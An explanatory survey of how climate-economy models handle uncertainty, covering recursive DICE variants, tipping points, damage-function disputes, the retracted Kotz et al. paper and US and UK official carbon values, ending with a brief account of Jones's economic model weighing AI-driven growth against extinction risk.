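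Separating the two in Crost and Traeger's model showed, unexpectedly, that raising risk aversion from 0 to 9.5 hardly changed the best carbon tax. Reducing $1/\psi$ from 2 to two-thirds raised the tax by about 70% at the start of the century, mostly by lowering the discount rate. But the model draws a new climate sensitivity every year, so good and bad draws partly cancel. A single unknown value that persists for centuries is a much greater risk, so risk aversion might matter more in a model that used one.

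### Growth risk and tipping points

The best-known recursive model is DSICE, a stochastic version of DICE. Cai, Judd and Lontzek (2015), in *The Social Cost of Carbon with Economic and Climate Risks*, added random shocks to productivity growth, some of which last several years. They chose the shocks to match the ups and downs of US consumption, and set $\gamma$ at 10 and $\psi$ at 1.5. The social cost of carbon for 2005 was $61 per tonne of carbon, compared with $37 in a version with no risk and Nordhaus's preferences (about $17 and $10 per tonne of CO2).

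They present this as a 65% increase due to growth risk, but the comparison also changes the preferences. Without risk, raising $\psi$ to 1.5 increases their carbon cost from $37 to $94 per tonne of carbon. Adding growth risk then lowers it to $61, so growth risk alone does not always raise the carbon cost. If $\psi$ stays at Nordhaus's 0.5, adding the same growth risk and risk aversion raises the cost from $37 to $61.

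The spread of future costs is a more robust result. The mean cost in 2100 is $286 per tonne of carbon, with a 10% chance of more than $700 and a 1% chance of more than $1,200 (about $78, $191 and $327 per tonne of CO2). The right carbon price in 2100 depends on how the economy has grown by then.

Cai, Judd and Lontzek also added a tipping point, whose probability in any year is

$$p=1-e^{-\lambda\,(T-T_0)}$$

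when warming $T$ is above a safe level $T_0$, and zero otherwise. The hazard rate $\lambda$ sets how fast the danger rises with temperature. With an illustrative $\lambda$ of 0.0025, a world that stays 2 °C above the safe level has a 0.5% chance of tipping each year and a 39% chance over a century. Once tipping starts, the damage grows in stages and never reverses, even if the planet cools. With both growth risk and tipping risk, their main estimate is $125 per tonne of carbon (about $34 per tonne of CO2), and one plausible set of tipping assumptions gives $354 (about $97).

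Part of the carbon cost comes from the chance that one more tonne will trigger the tipping point. Once the tipping point has been triggered, that part disappears because the planner can no longer prevent it. In his review of these models, Cai reports that the carbon cost drops immediately, although most of the damage is still to come.

This changes when tipping points affect one another. *Risk of multiple interacting tipping points should encourage rapid CO2 emission reduction* (Cai, Lenton and Lontzek, 2016) models five: collapse of the Atlantic Ocean circulation, loss of the Greenland ice sheet, loss of the West Antarctic ice sheet, dieback of the Amazon rainforest, and a shift to a more persistent El Niño. Their likelihoods and interactions come from an expert elicitation. In one simulated future, Greenland tips first and the carbon cost jumps, because the meltwater makes an Atlantic collapse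 more likely. When the Atlantic circulation later collapses, the cost falls steeply.

The five tipping points and Epstein-Zin preferences together raise the carbon cost for 2010 from $15 to $116 per tonne of CO2. The planner eliminates 56% of emissions at once, instead of 18%, and all of them by 2050. This reduces the chance of any tipping event by 2100 from 46% to 11%.

The runs with different preferences show where the increase comes from:

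| Preferences | No tipping points | Five tipping points |
|---|---|---|
| DICE ($\gamma=1.45$, $\psi=0.69$) | $15 | $28 |
| Only $\psi$ raised ($\gamma=0.67$, $\psi=1.5$) | $36 | $104 |
| Main Epstein-Zin case ($\gamma=3.07$, $\psi=1.5$) | $36 | $116 |

(Risk aversion has no effect without tipping points, because nothing else in this version is random.)

With Nordhaus's preferences, the tipping points less than double the cost. Greater risk aversion adds only $12. Most of the eightfold rise depends on the higher $\psi$, which gives more weight to a richer future. The result therefore partly repeats the Stern dispute over discounting. Interactions between the tipping points add just $7 to the initial cost, though their effect is dramatic in some futures.

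Cai, Lenton and Lontzek assume that the five events reduce world output by 5 to 15% each, and by 38% if all of them run to completion. They call these damage figures "the most problematic and debatable part" of their inputs. When they varied the damage and the speed of each transition, the carbon cost ranged from $50 to $166 per tonne of CO2. Even the lowest value is more than three times their starting figure, but it too depends on the higher $\psi$.

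### Carbon as a risky asset

Bauer and colleagues based their carbon-price model on the idea that emission cuts can work like insurance, paying off most when people are poor (a negative climate beta). Their planner, who has Epstein-Zin preferences, moves along a branching tree from 2020 to 2250. Each branch leads to a climate that does either more or less damage than expected. The planner still faces many possible futures in 2030 but only two in 2150. The risk of high damage in the distant future leads the planner to make deep cuts early. With a discount rate of 2% or less, the best policy keeps warming below 2 °C by 2100, even with pessimistic assumptions about the cost of cuts.

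The tree has only six decision dates, a minor limitation that keeps the model quick to run and easy to follow. A more serious limitation is that income before climate damage grows at a fixed rate. People in the model can be unexpectedly poor only because of climate change or the cost of preventing it, so emission cuts act as insurance by construction. DSICE lets growth vary randomly, so it does not build in that result.

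### Whether to wait for better information

Waiting has an option value when it could reveal that an expensive, irreversible step is unnecessary. Suppose a clean power station costs $100 million and is equally likely to prevent $80 million of damage in every one of the next three decades or none at all. If the owners build now, the average net benefit is $20 million. If they wait a decade to learn whether the damage is high, and build only if it is, they gain $60 million half the time, an average of $30 million, so they should wait, ignoring discounting.

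But emissions are also hard to reverse. If another decade of pollution brings a 5% chance of a permanent loss of $400 million, waiting is worth only $10 million and the owners should build now. We cannot tell from theory alone which irreversibility matters more. Cai (2020), in *The Role of Uncertainty in Controlling Climate Change*, rejects a "wait and see" approach because carbon warms the planet for so long and some changes, such as the collapse of an ice sheet, would last for millennia. In the simulations in *Optimal carbon abatement in a stochastic equilibrium model with climate change*, waiting ten years cuts the probability of stabilizing the climate from 60% to 30%, and waiting twenty years cuts it to less than 10%.

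Planners can also learn while they act. In Lemoine and Rudik's recursive version of DICE, the planner is uncertain about climate sensitivity and updates her estimate every time she observes the temperature. The best carbon tax for 2005 was $7.80 per tonne of CO2 without uncertainty, $7.87 with uncertainty but no learning, and $8.52 when she expected to learn.

Expecting better information raises the tax because in a warm year the planet is hotter and the planner also learns that it is probably more sensitive than she thought. She cuts emissions now to protect herself against that combination. Higher emissions would produce a clearer signal and help her learn faster, which is a reason for a lower tax, but this effect is weaker in this model.

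All these effects are small, partly because the oceans delay warming, which limits how much climate sensitivity can matter within a few years. *Optimally climate sensitive policy*, which also uses a recursive version of DICE, reports that the prospect of learning does not change the best policy. Other recursive studies have found larger effects of uncertainty. The evidence gives little support for delaying emissions cuts until scientists know more about climate sensitivity. It is less informative about learning how much damage extreme warming would do, since few observations will be available until the warming has happened.

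### Computing limits

The Bellman equation requires a value for every situation the planner might face, and the number of situations grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With ten values for each variable, the nine variables in the original DSICE would give a billion combinations, and the sixteen in the version with five tipping points would give ten million billion. Cai, Judd and Lontzek avoided a full grid by fitting smooth curves between selected points, but their study still took a few million core hours on a supercomputer, each million equivalent to more than a century on a single processor core.

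Modellers therefore had to choose which risks to include. Crost and Traeger left out the delay between emissions and warming to reduce the number of state variables. Others look for equations they can solve by hand. *Uncertainty in the Analytic Climate Economy* (Traeger 2020) builds long-term risk into a model of this kind. Its exact solution shows clearly what drives the carbon tax, but only certain forms of the equations can be solved this way.

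A neural network can also learn an approximation of $V$ from simulated futures, which concentrates computation on situations that are likely to arise. Matsui, Murakami, Myrvoll and colleagues (2024) used neural networks to solve a version of DICE with five sources of uncertainty, too many for a grid. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues expect such methods to make it practical to solve models with several regions and several kinds of risk. Someone must still supply the probability of each tipping point and the damage it would cause.

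## Errors of model structure that sampling does not reveal

Faster computers let modellers sample more inputs, but every draw goes through the same equations. If one of those equations has the wrong form, every run repeats the mistake, and even a very wide range of results can exclude the truth. This structural uncertainty is easiest to see in the damage function.

### Two curves that nearly agree at 3 °C

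Weitzman thought that quadratic damage functions gave implausibly low losses at high temperatures, Cai explains. In 2012 he added a term with a much higher exponent, so that 6 °C of warming would cost half of output:

$$\text{share of output lost}=1-\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{T}{20.46}\right)^2+\left(\frac{T}{6.081}\right)^{6.754}}$$

Without the last term, this is almost the same as the curve in DICE-2016.

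| Warming | Quadratic term only | Weitzman's variant | DICE-2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 °C | 2.1% | 2.9% | 3.1% |
| 4 °C | 3.7% | 8.9% | 5.5% |
| 6 °C | 7.9% | 50% | 12.5% |

At 3 °C, DICE-2023 gives a slightly larger loss than Weitzman's variant. Most damage studies cover warming of roughly this size, so they can't show which curve is right.

Suppose a modeller keeps only the quadratic term and draws its coefficient from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of half the mean. The 5 to 95% range for the loss at 6 °C is then 1.5 to 14% of output. Although this ninefold spread suggests that the modeller has allowed for great uncertainty, a loss of 50% would require a coefficient more than 20 standard deviations above the mean. That coefficient would also imply a 20% loss at 3 °C, so no draw can produce a small loss at 3 °C and a ruinous one at 6 °C.

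Hope and Ackerman also varied the exponent, which turns part of the structural question into a parameter that can be sampled. If the loss at 3 °C stays at 2.1%, an exponent of 3, the highest in PAGE09, gives a loss of 15% at 6 °C, and an exponent of 5, the highest in the Ackerman study, gives 41%. But a modeller can do this only for alternatives she has already thought of.

### Damage to the level of output or to its growth

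DICE subtracts climate damage from each year's output, but warming has no effect on productivity growth in the model. Warming might slow that growth, for example by discouraging innovation.

Suppose output would normally grow by 2% a year, and 1 °C of permanent warming lowers it by 1% in the first year. Two assumptions fit that year's data exactly. If warming damages the level of output, the economy stays 1% below its old path, and after a century it is 7.17 times its original size instead of 7.24. If warming damages growth, the economy loses another 1% every year, and after a century it is only 2.65 times its original size, 63% below its old path.

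Only 579 of the 14,152 carbon-cost estimates that Tol collected assume that climate change directly affects growth. A distribution that counts every estimate equally would therefore give growth effects a weight of about 4%, although nobody chose that figure as a probability.

Recent evidence mostly favours level effects. Dong, Tol and Wang (2025), in *The Effects of Climate and Weather on Economic Output*, used data for regions within nearly all countries and found that weather shocks affect output only temporarily, with no statistically significant long-run effect on growth except in the coldest and hottest places. This is a reason to give permanent growth effects a low but nonzero weight.

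### A much larger estimate from global temperature

Level effects can also be very large. Most researchers compare a country's output in hot and cool years, after removing the effects of anything that affected all countries in the same year. This prevents a global recession from distorting the results, but it also removes any damage that a warmer planet does to all countries at once.

*The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change* (Bilal and Känzig, 2026) instead used natural swings in global mean temperature. In data for 173 countries from 1960 to 2019, a temperature shock, scaled up to 1 °C, reduced world output per person by 14% at its peak, six years later. Because such shocks partly fade, the paper estimated that a permanent rise of 1 °C would reduce output per person by more, 22%. The estimate from a longer record, covering 43 countries since 1860, was 34%. Earlier studies had found reductions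 of 1 to 3%. Global temperature predicts droughts, extreme winds and extreme rainfall better than local temperature does. Together with extreme heat, these events account for about half of the estimated effect.

Bilal and Känzig assumed level effects and still estimated, using global temperature, a social cost of carbon above $1,200 per tonne of CO2 (about $4,400 per tonne of carbon), with a 95% confidence interval of $399 to $2,015. When they fitted the same model to local temperature, the cost was $149 per tonne of CO2. The interval excludes this lower estimate, even though local temperature is the more usual kind of evidence. It allows for sampling error if the global method is right, but not for the chance that the method is wrong.

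The headline loss has also risen since Bilal and Känzig's November 2024 draft, which put it at 12% per degree, with a carbon cost of $1,367 per tonne of CO2. Much of the increase probably comes from reporting the effect of permanent warming instead of the peak effect of a shock.

The main weakness of the global method is that it has only one temperature observation per year. Anything else that hurt the world economy after hot years could distort the result. *Economic Impacts of Climate Change in the United States* (2025), a synthesis of recent studies, leaves out Bilal and Känzig's estimate because such confounders are harder to control for in global analyses. Bilal and Känzig did control for recessions, commodity prices and interest rates, and their results hardly changed.

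Curtin and Burgess (2026), in *The empirically inscrutable climate-economy relationship*, doubt that any method can recover this relationship from historical data. In a summary of the paper, Curtin objects that the global method treats 0.1 °C of warming from El Niño as equivalent to 0.1 °C from climate change, and reports that the results from the 173-country data are sensitive to El Niño. Bilal and Känzig say their estimates were similar when they excluded El Niño and volcanic eruptions.

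Studies of local temperature are also sensitive to a few observations. Curtin says that removing six of more than 6,000 observations from an influential 2015 study weakens its estimated effect by about a quarter. Rwanda's genocide happened in a hot year and Armenia's post-Soviet collapse in a cold one, so both events affect what such a model predicts for the United States.

Schötz, Hassel and Otto (2026), in *Statistical learning for climate-GDP panels*, tested more than 700 climate variables on data they had held back, and found that annual mean temperature did not help predict economic growth. The historical record therefore gives little help in choosing between damage functions. The result does not show that warming is harmless, since wars and booms could easily hide a real effect.

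Researchers also usually treat past weather records as exact. *Observational uncertainty is the primary source of climate uncertainty in impacts projections* reports that allowing for errors in these records widens the climate-related spread in projected damage by up to 300%.

### The retracted *Nature* paper

On 17 April 2024, Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research published "The economic commitment of climate change" in *Nature*. They estimated that climate change would reduce world income by 19% within 26 years, at a cost of $38 trillion a year by 2049. They used data on regions within countries, about 20 per country, which gave them roughly ten times as many observations as a country-level study.

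One of two critiques published in August 2025, by Tom Bearpark and colleagues, found errors in the data for Uzbekistan. The Potsdam Institute's *Questions and answers about Nature study on economic damages* (2025) traces them to figures for 1995–1999 that were converted at market exchange rates instead of purchasing power rates, which created a false jump in output between 1999 and 2000. Leaving out Uzbekistan reduced the projected loss in 2100 from 62% to 23%, according to Slashdot's *Top Journal Retracts Study Predicting Catastrophic Climate Toll*.

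Schötz (2025), in *Matters Arising*, made a more general objection. Kotz and his co-authors had treated regions of the same country as independent, but the growth their model leaves unexplained has an average correlation of 0.65 between those regions. For estimating an average, 20 regions with that correlation provide about as much information as 1.5 independent ones. When Schötz allowed for this, the results were no longer statistically significant. The year in which losses under high and low emissions become detectably different moved from 2049 to beyond 2100.

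The Potsdam team corrected the data, added further controls and allowed for correlation between regions up to 500 km apart. The central estimate fell only from 18.8% to 17.4%, but the likely range widened from 11–29% to 6–31%. The team accepted that the changes were too substantial for a correction and retracted the paper on 3 December 2025 (Retraction Watch, 2025). They planned to submit a revised version for peer review.

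EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn’t broken* defends the field partly by pointing out how little the central estimate changed. The small change is reassuring about the Uzbek error but not about the uncertainty. Schötz told Retraction Watch that the revision had not resolved his objection. The Potsdam team says correlation between regions is very low beyond 500 km. Schötz found an average correlation of 0.66 between regions more than 1,000 km apart in the same country, and about zero between regions that far apart in different countries. Averaging over all distant pairs would hide the correlation within countries, so a correction based only on distance probably still understates the uncertainty.

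### An error in DICE's climate equations

Even the physical half of a climate-economy model can contain errors that its main result does not reveal. *The climate in climate economics* (Folini, Kübler and colleagues, 2022) compared DICE-2016 with the large climate models that scientists use. Under the optimal policy, DICE-2016's temperatures fell outside the range of those models. Folini and colleagues kept the equations and refitted the parameters. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (Scheidegger, 2026) explains that one fault of DICE-2016 was that it left too much carbon in the air.

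The new version gives a similar social cost of carbon, so checking that figure alone would not have revealed the problem. But the optimal long-run temperature is almost 1 °C lower, and the social cost of carbon is much less sensitive to the discount rate. Some of the sensitivity that economists had attributed to discounting in DICE-2016 therefore came from its faulty climate model. With quadratic damage, the social cost of carbon also varies by up to a factor of four across defensible calibrations, depending on which climate model they imitate.

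### Should economists abandon these models?

Pindyck has argued since 2013 that integrated assessment models give a false impression of knowledge. He says a modeller can get almost any carbon cost by choosing the discount rate and the damage function, and the computer makes the result look scientific. The usual reply is that explicit equations let other people find mistakes, as Folini and her co-authors did. Pindyck's own alternative was to survey experts, but his estimate also depended heavily on his choices, in this case whose answers he counted.

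Stern, Stiglitz and Taylor (2021), in *The Economics of Immense Risk, Urgent Action and Radical Change*, are more concerned with what the models leave out. They think better research could improve the damage functions and the treatment of inequality, but that other omissions would be very hard to fix, such as market failures besides pollution and technologies that get cheaper as more people use them. In their view, the most serious problem is that no model that maximises expected welfare can handle outcomes whose probabilities nobody can state.

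They prefer a "guardrail" approach, in which governments choose a temperature limit that avoids the most extreme damage and check that they can meet it at an acceptable cost. Nordhaus accepts that his results are sensitive to the model's specification, but he considers a 1.5 °C limit essentially infeasible. This dispute remains under a guardrail, because someone still has to decide which risks are intolerable and how much to pay to avoid them.

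The structure of DICE makes an economic collapse very difficult to produce. Damage in the model never stops productivity from growing or causes a war. If output per person grows by 1.9% a year for 80 years, it rises 4.5-fold. Losing half of it would still leave people more than twice as rich as today, and they would be poorer only if the loss exceeded about 78%. Ackerman and his co-authors did make consumption collapse in DICE by combining a steep damage function with high climate sensitivity, so Keen, Lenton and colleagues (2021) go too far when they claim, in *Economists' erroneous estimates of damages from climate change*, that the model cannot produce a collapse however severe the damage.

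Keen and colleagues are more persuasive about tipping points. Nordhaus read a 2008 survey led by the climate scientist Timothy Lenton as finding no critical tipping points below 3 °C of warming on a timescale under 300 years, and cited it to justify a smooth damage curve. But Lenton, who co-wrote the critique with Keen, had put the threshold for Greenland's ice sheet at 1 to 2 °C. The 300 years was the time the ice would take to melt, not the time it would take to reach the threshold. DICE-2023 partly answers this criticism by adding a loss of 1% of output at 3 °C of warming to account for tipping points.

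In February 2026, the University of Exeter and the think tank Carbon Tracker extended the criticism to the models that central banks and investors use. Their report, *Recalibrating Climate Risk*, draws on the judgement of more than 60 climate scientists. It concludes that these models increasingly understate the risk as the world warms, because they miss extreme events and shocks that compound one another. Climate scientists are well placed to identify missing hazards but have no special evidence on how much economic output those hazards would destroy, so the report gives stronger grounds for distrusting low estimates than for accepting any particular higher one.

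### Remedies and what they cost

One remedy is to use several models. In the comparison by Gillingham and colleagues, differences between models accounted for most of the variance in the carbon cost, which a study of any one model would have missed. But if every model applies damage to the level of output, the set still excludes growth effects. Combining models also requires choosing weights. With estimates of $149 and $1,200 per tonne of CO2, a 10% weight on the higher figure gives an average of $254, and equal weights give about $675.

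Robust decision methods avoid such weights. The analyst tests each policy against many possible futures and looks for one that does tolerably well in all of them. Suppose modest emission cuts cost 1% of output and lead to 4 °C of warming, while deep cuts cost 4% and lead to 3 °C. Ignoring timing, the damage curves above give these total losses:

| Policy | Quadratic damage | Weitzman's variant |
|---|---|---|
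| Modest cuts | 4.7% | 9.9% |
| Deep cuts | 6.1% | 6.9% |

Deep cuts are worse than modest cuts by 1.4% of output if the quadratic curve is right, but modest cuts are worse by 3.0% if Weitzman's is. A planner who wants to minimise her greatest possible regret therefore chooses deep cuts, without having to estimate how likely either curve is.

The drawback is that the planner's choice now depends on which futures the analyst includes. If the analyst adds a future with quadratic damage in which deep cuts cost 8% of output, the greatest regret from deep cuts rises to 5.4% and the planner switches to modest cuts.

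Ambiguity aversion is a compromise between the two approaches. The planner gives each model a probability but does not fully trust these probabilities, so she puts extra weight on the models in which her policy does badly. In the example, deep cuts have the lower expected loss only if Weitzman's variant has a probability above 32%. A planner who thinks it is 20% would normally choose modest cuts, but if she is averse enough to ambiguity, she will act as if it were above 32% and choose deep cuts. Someone has to decide how averse she should be, and people's ordinary investments offer little guidance on how much to distrust a damage function. If she also learns over time which model is right, her confidence in each one becomes another state variable, which makes a recursive model even harder to solve.

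## How governments turned distributions into an official carbon cost

A regulator can't enter a whole distribution in a table of costs and benefits. Suppose a fuel economy rule costs $300 million and prevents 10 million tonnes of CO2 emissions. The rule fails a cost-benefit test if the carbon cost is $21 per tonne and passes if it is $35. In 2010 the US government adopted both figures, which came from the same three models at different discount rates.

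Before that, each agency chose its own values. The Department of Transportation used $2 per tonne of CO2 for damage within the United States and $33 for damage worldwide in one rule, while the Department of Energy used a range of $0 to $20. In 2008 a federal appeals court rejected a fuel economy rule that ignored the value of emission cuts. The court accepted that estimates varied but held that the value was "certainly not zero", according to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in its *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023).

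### The 2010 procedure

The Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Carbon's *Technical Support Document* (2010) describes how officials from twelve agencies and White House offices ran the DICE, FUND and PAGE models. They used the same climate sensitivity distribution, scenarios and discount rates in all three, and left everything else as the modellers had set it.

For climate sensitivity, the group fitted four distributions to the IPCC's 2007 assessment. All four had a median of 3 °C, a two-thirds chance of a value between 2 and 4.5 °C, and no chance of one above 10 °C, but their 95th percentiles ranged from 5.2 to 7.1 °C. The group chose the distribution with the longest tail, the one that the feedback formula produces when feedbacks are normally distributed. It did so partly because of this physical basis and partly because the 95th percentile was close to the average from 21 earlier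 studies. Nordhaus had criticised Weitzman for averaging studies in this way. The 2020 assessment by Sherwood and colleagues put the 95th percentile at only 4.7 °C.

The group also chose five scenarios for population, output and emissions. In four of them, CO2 reaches 612 to 889 parts per million by 2100. In the fifth, the world limits greenhouse gases to the equivalent of 550 parts per million of CO2. The officials decided that they had too little evidence to estimate how likely each scenario was, and they weighted all five equally, which has the same effect as giving each a 20% probability.

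For each combination of model, scenario and discount rate, they produced 10,000 estimates of the damage from extra emissions up to 2300. This gave 45 distributions (three models, five scenarios and three rates). They pooled the 15 distributions at each rate with equal weight and took the mean of the resulting 150,000 estimates. These are the results for a tonne of CO2 emitted in 2010, in 2007 dollars, with each model's figures averaged over the five scenarios:

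| | 5% | 3% | 2.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICE | $9.0 | $28.3 | $42.2 |
| PAGE | $6.5 | $29.9 | $49.4 |
| FUND | −$1.4 | $6.0 | $13.6 |
| Official value (all three) | $4.7 | $21.4 | $35.1 |

FUND's value is negative at a 5% discount rate because moderate warming brings some benefits in that model, such as higher crop yields, and the high rate gives little weight to the later harm. Without FUND, the central value would have been $29 instead of $21, so equal weighting lowered the official figure by about a quarter, even though it may look neutral.

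The group published a fourth value, $64.9 per tonne of CO2, which is the 95th percentile at the 3% rate. EPA later explained that this allowed for society's aversion to risk, which the models left out. The allowance is crude because a 95th percentile shows where the worst 5% of results begin but not how bad they get. The percentile also depends on how many inputs each modeller treated as uncertain. At 3%, DICE and PAGE have almost the same mean, but the 95th percentile averages $56 in DICE and $112 in PAGE.

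The models disagreed by more than even PAGE's wide range. At low levels of warming, FUND's damage estimate was well below PAGE's 5th percentile, and DICE's was about equal to PAGE's 95th.

### Why discounting stayed outside the random draws

The officials wrote that they would ideally have modelled uncertainty about the discount rate as they did for climate sensitivity. They kept the rates separate because the carbon cost is very sensitive to the choice of rate and economists had not agreed on the right one.

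They based the three rates mainly on market returns. The central rate of 3% was close to the after-tax return on US government bonds. The 5% rate reflected the after-tax return on shares, in case climate damage is largest when the economy does well. They got the lowest rate, 2.5%, by starting from 3% and averaging the results of Newell and Pizer's two models to allow for uncertain future interest rates. They thought ethical arguments could support rates from 1.4 to 3.1%, but found the lower end hard to justify.

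Drawing the three rates with equal probability would have given a mean of about $20 per tonne of CO2, almost the same as the central value. But it would have hidden that the choice of rate changes the result more than sevenfold.

### Modules, GIVE and the 2023 values

The group later repeated the exercise with newer versions of the three models. The original document gave a central value of $26, in 2007 dollars, for a tonne of CO2 emitted in 2020. By 2021, the group had raised that value to $51, in 2020 dollars. Inflation accounts for only about a quarter of the increase.

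In 2017 the National Academies advised the government to replace the three complete models with a framework of four modules: population, growth and emissions; climate; damage; and discounting. Specialists could then update one module without rebuilding the rest. *Updated Estimates of the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases*, from the US think tank Resources for the Future (RFF), quotes the Academies' advice that the discounting module should link the discount rate to economic growth. RFF helped develop a model of this kind, the Greenhouse Gas Impact Value Estimator (GIVE).

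GIVE uses 10,000 random draws. Each draw combines a path for population, growth and emissions up to 2300, one of 2,237 sets of climate inputs, and values for the effects of warming on crops and deaths. Researchers generated the paths from statistical models and expert elicitation. The 5 to 95% range for average growth in income per person is 0.17 to 2.7% a year. By 2300, people would be about 1.6 times as rich as in 2020 at the bottom of that range and well over 1,000 times as rich at the top.

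GIVE's mean carbon cost is $185 per tonne of CO2 for 2020, in 2020 dollars, with a 5 to 95% range of $44 to $413. Deaths from heat and cold contribute $90 of the mean, agriculture $84, energy use in buildings $9 and sea-level rise $2. The deaths figure depends on a contentious choice to set the value of a statistical life in proportion to national income. A death counts for about $10 million in the United States and a tenth of that in a country with a tenth of the income.

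GIVE's developers started from the 2016 version of DICE and replaced its parts in turn:

| Change, added to those above it | Mean, $ per tonne of CO2 |
|---|---|
| DICE-2016 | 44 |
| New climate model, new projections for growth and emissions, and growth-linked discounting that starts near 3% | 59 |
| New damage functions | 80 |
| Discount rate that starts near 2% instead of 3% | 185 |

The last step, lowering the discount rate, accounts for $105 of the $141 increase, but that amount depends on the order of the steps. The new damage functions multiply the cost by about 1.4, and the lower discount rate multiplies it by about 2.3. If the developers had lowered the rate first, the damage functions would probably have added about $49 instead of $21, though the discount rate would still have had the largest effect.

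EPA's 2023 report used GIVE's damage module, a second detailed module, and a damage function based on a survey of published studies. EPA ran each with discount rates that started near 2.5%, 2% and 1.5%, then averaged the three sets of results at each rate. This gave 2020 values of $120, $190 and $340 per tonne of CO2, in 2020 dollars. The $190 figure is about $697 per tonne of carbon. The discount rate in each run now depended on economic growth in that run, so the random draws included some of the uncertainty about discounting.

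In EPA's *Peer Reviewer Comments by Charge Questions* (2023), the economist Maureen Cropper, an outside reviewer, called the report "a huge advance". At each discount rate, the highest of the three damage modules gave a carbon cost only 9 to 19% above the lowest. This agreement offers only limited reassurance, because EPA's modelling leaves out most damage from extreme weather and tipping points. Bilal and Känzig's estimate of more than $1,200 per tonne of CO2 is several times higher than any official value.

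### How the US government stopped using a carbon cost

The first Trump administration had already cut the figure without changing the models. From 2017 to 2020, EPA tried to count only damage within the United States and used discount rates of 3% and 7%. The official carbon cost fell to about $1–$7 per tonne of CO2. President Biden restored the global figure in 2021.

On 20 January 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that disbanded the interagency group again and withdrew its estimates. In May, the acting head of the White House office that reviews regulations issued Clark (2025), *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154, Entitled "Unleashing American Energy"*, which tells agencies to consider greenhouse gases only as far as the law plainly requires. It says that even agencies that must count tonnes of emissions should not put a dollar value on them, because the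 uncertainties "are too great". Clark argues that setting such uncertain figures beside more concrete costs and benefits would mislead the public.

Clark lists eight uncertainties, including future growth, population, technology, the economic effects of warming and the discount rate. These are real problems, but modellers have spent decades representing them with distributions or alternative values. The first item on the list, whether greenhouse gases from human activity are changing the climate at all, is much weaker. Even in 2010, the government's distribution gave only a 1.3% chance that doubling CO2 would cause less than 1.5 °C of warming.

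The government has since moved towards ending regulation of these emissions. In February 2026, EPA repealed the finding that had allowed it to regulate climate pollution from vehicles (Chemnick, 2026, *A Supreme Court case may be slowing Trump's next climate rollback*). On 14 September it repealed most of the 2024 carbon standards for power plants and proposed to repeal the rest. CBS News' *EPA to eliminate limits on climate pollution from power plants* (2026) reported that immediate legal challenges were likely. Agencies no longer have a common carbon cost to use in such decisions.

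EPA (2026) estimates that the September repeal will save up to $310 billion. If each tonne of CO2 does $190 of damage, an extra 1.6 billion tonnes would cancel out the full saving. At $7 a tonne, it would take 44 billion tonnes, more than the world emits in a year. If the analysis gives climate damage no dollar value, no amount of extra emissions can make the repeal fail a cost-benefit test.

### Britain's target-based values

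Since 2009 the British government has based the carbon values it uses to appraise policies on the cost of meeting its emission targets, rather than on the damage emissions cause. Analysts rank the available ways of cutting emissions from cheapest to most expensive and work up the list until the cuts add up to the target. The carbon value is the cost per tonne of the last cut they need. In 2021 the central value was £245 per tonne of CO2, with a range of 50% either way.

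Suppose the target requires a cut of 100 million tonnes, and the last few million tonnes cost £240 each to cut. Departments should adopt any measure that costs less than £240 per tonne. If cheaper batteries bring the cost of those last cuts down to £180 per tonne, the carbon value falls to £180, although a tonne of CO2 does as much harm as before. If scientists discover that the climate is more sensitive than they thought, the value stays the same until the government tightens the target.

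Once a country has settled on a target, this method shows which policies meet it cheaply. A minister also can't lower the carbon value by choosing a higher discount rate for climate damage. But the method replaces uncertainty about damage with uncertainty about the cost of future technology, and it cannot show whether the target is worth meeting. EPA therefore rejects target-based values as a substitute for damage estimates in cost-benefit analysis. Britain has to weigh the uncertain damage when it sets the target, much as in the "guardrail" approach that Stern, Stiglitz and Taylor recommend.

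### Can officials pick any number?

Critics of the carbon cost say that such a wide range of estimates lets officials choose whatever figure suits their policy. The US record gives them some support, since the main official value rose within six years from at most $7 per tonne of CO2 to $51 and then to $190. The Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025) notes that some members of Congress question whether the method follows federal guidance, while others think the estimates are out of date and too low.

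The largest of these swings came from two choices made outside the random draws: whether to count damage abroad, which multiplies the figure by about seven, and which discount rate to use. Officials did not pick convenient results from the draws, and a narrower distribution for climate sensitivity would have left both choices open. The lower discount rate in 2023 was not purely political, since interest rates had fallen over several decades, but the decision to rely on interest rates at all was still a judgement.

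The usual reply to the critics is that leaving climate damage out of the total values it at zero, as does leaving it out of a model. Agencies put dollar values on other uncertain effects, such as savings of "up to" $310 billion. Instead of putting a dollar value on climate damage, they could report the tonnes of emissions beside the dollar total for officials to weigh, but Clark's guidance tells them to avoid this too unless the law requires it.

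A government that rejects a carbon cost of zero still has to decide how to discount and whose losses to count. Calculating the carbon cost at which a rule would break even can make those decisions visible. For the rule that costs $300 million and prevents 10 million tonnes, this is $30 per tonne of CO2. The rule passes easily at all three of EPA's 2023 values, and would still pass at the $80 from GIVE with a discount rate near 3%. If only damage within the United States counted, and global damage were still seven times domestic damage, the $190 value would fall to about $27 and the rule would narrowly fail.

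## How economic models of AI catastrophe handle uncertain inputs

Most economic models of AI catastrophe resemble DICE more than PAGE, in that the economist picks one value for each input and then tries a few others. The inputs are even less certain than those in climate models, and the results vary enormously. Under some versions, faster growth is worth a one-in-three chance of human extinction, while under others it isn't worth a chance of one in 80,000.

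### Faster growth against a chance of extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones starts by supposing that advanced AI raises consumption by 10% a year but brings a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. He also assumes that society can stop using AI at any time and keep what it has gained.

How long people should keep using AI despite the risk of catastrophe depends on how much they value staying alive. US agencies put the value of a statistical life at about $10 million, which for a 40-year-old with 40 years left is $250,000 per year of life, or about six times average annual consumption. If another year of AI adds 10% to consumption at a 1% risk of losing everything, it is worthwhile as long as a year of life is worth less than ten times annual consumption. That ratio rises as people grow richer, so eventually it passes ten and they should stop.

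In Jones's model, if AI carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction and the elasticity of marginal utility is 1, society should stop using AI after 40 years, when it is 55 times as rich and has run a 33% risk of extinction. With an elasticity of 2, it should stop after 4.5 years, when it is 57% richer and has run a 4% risk. If the yearly risk is 2%, society should never start using AI, at either elasticity. Jones describes both yearly risks as "completely made up".

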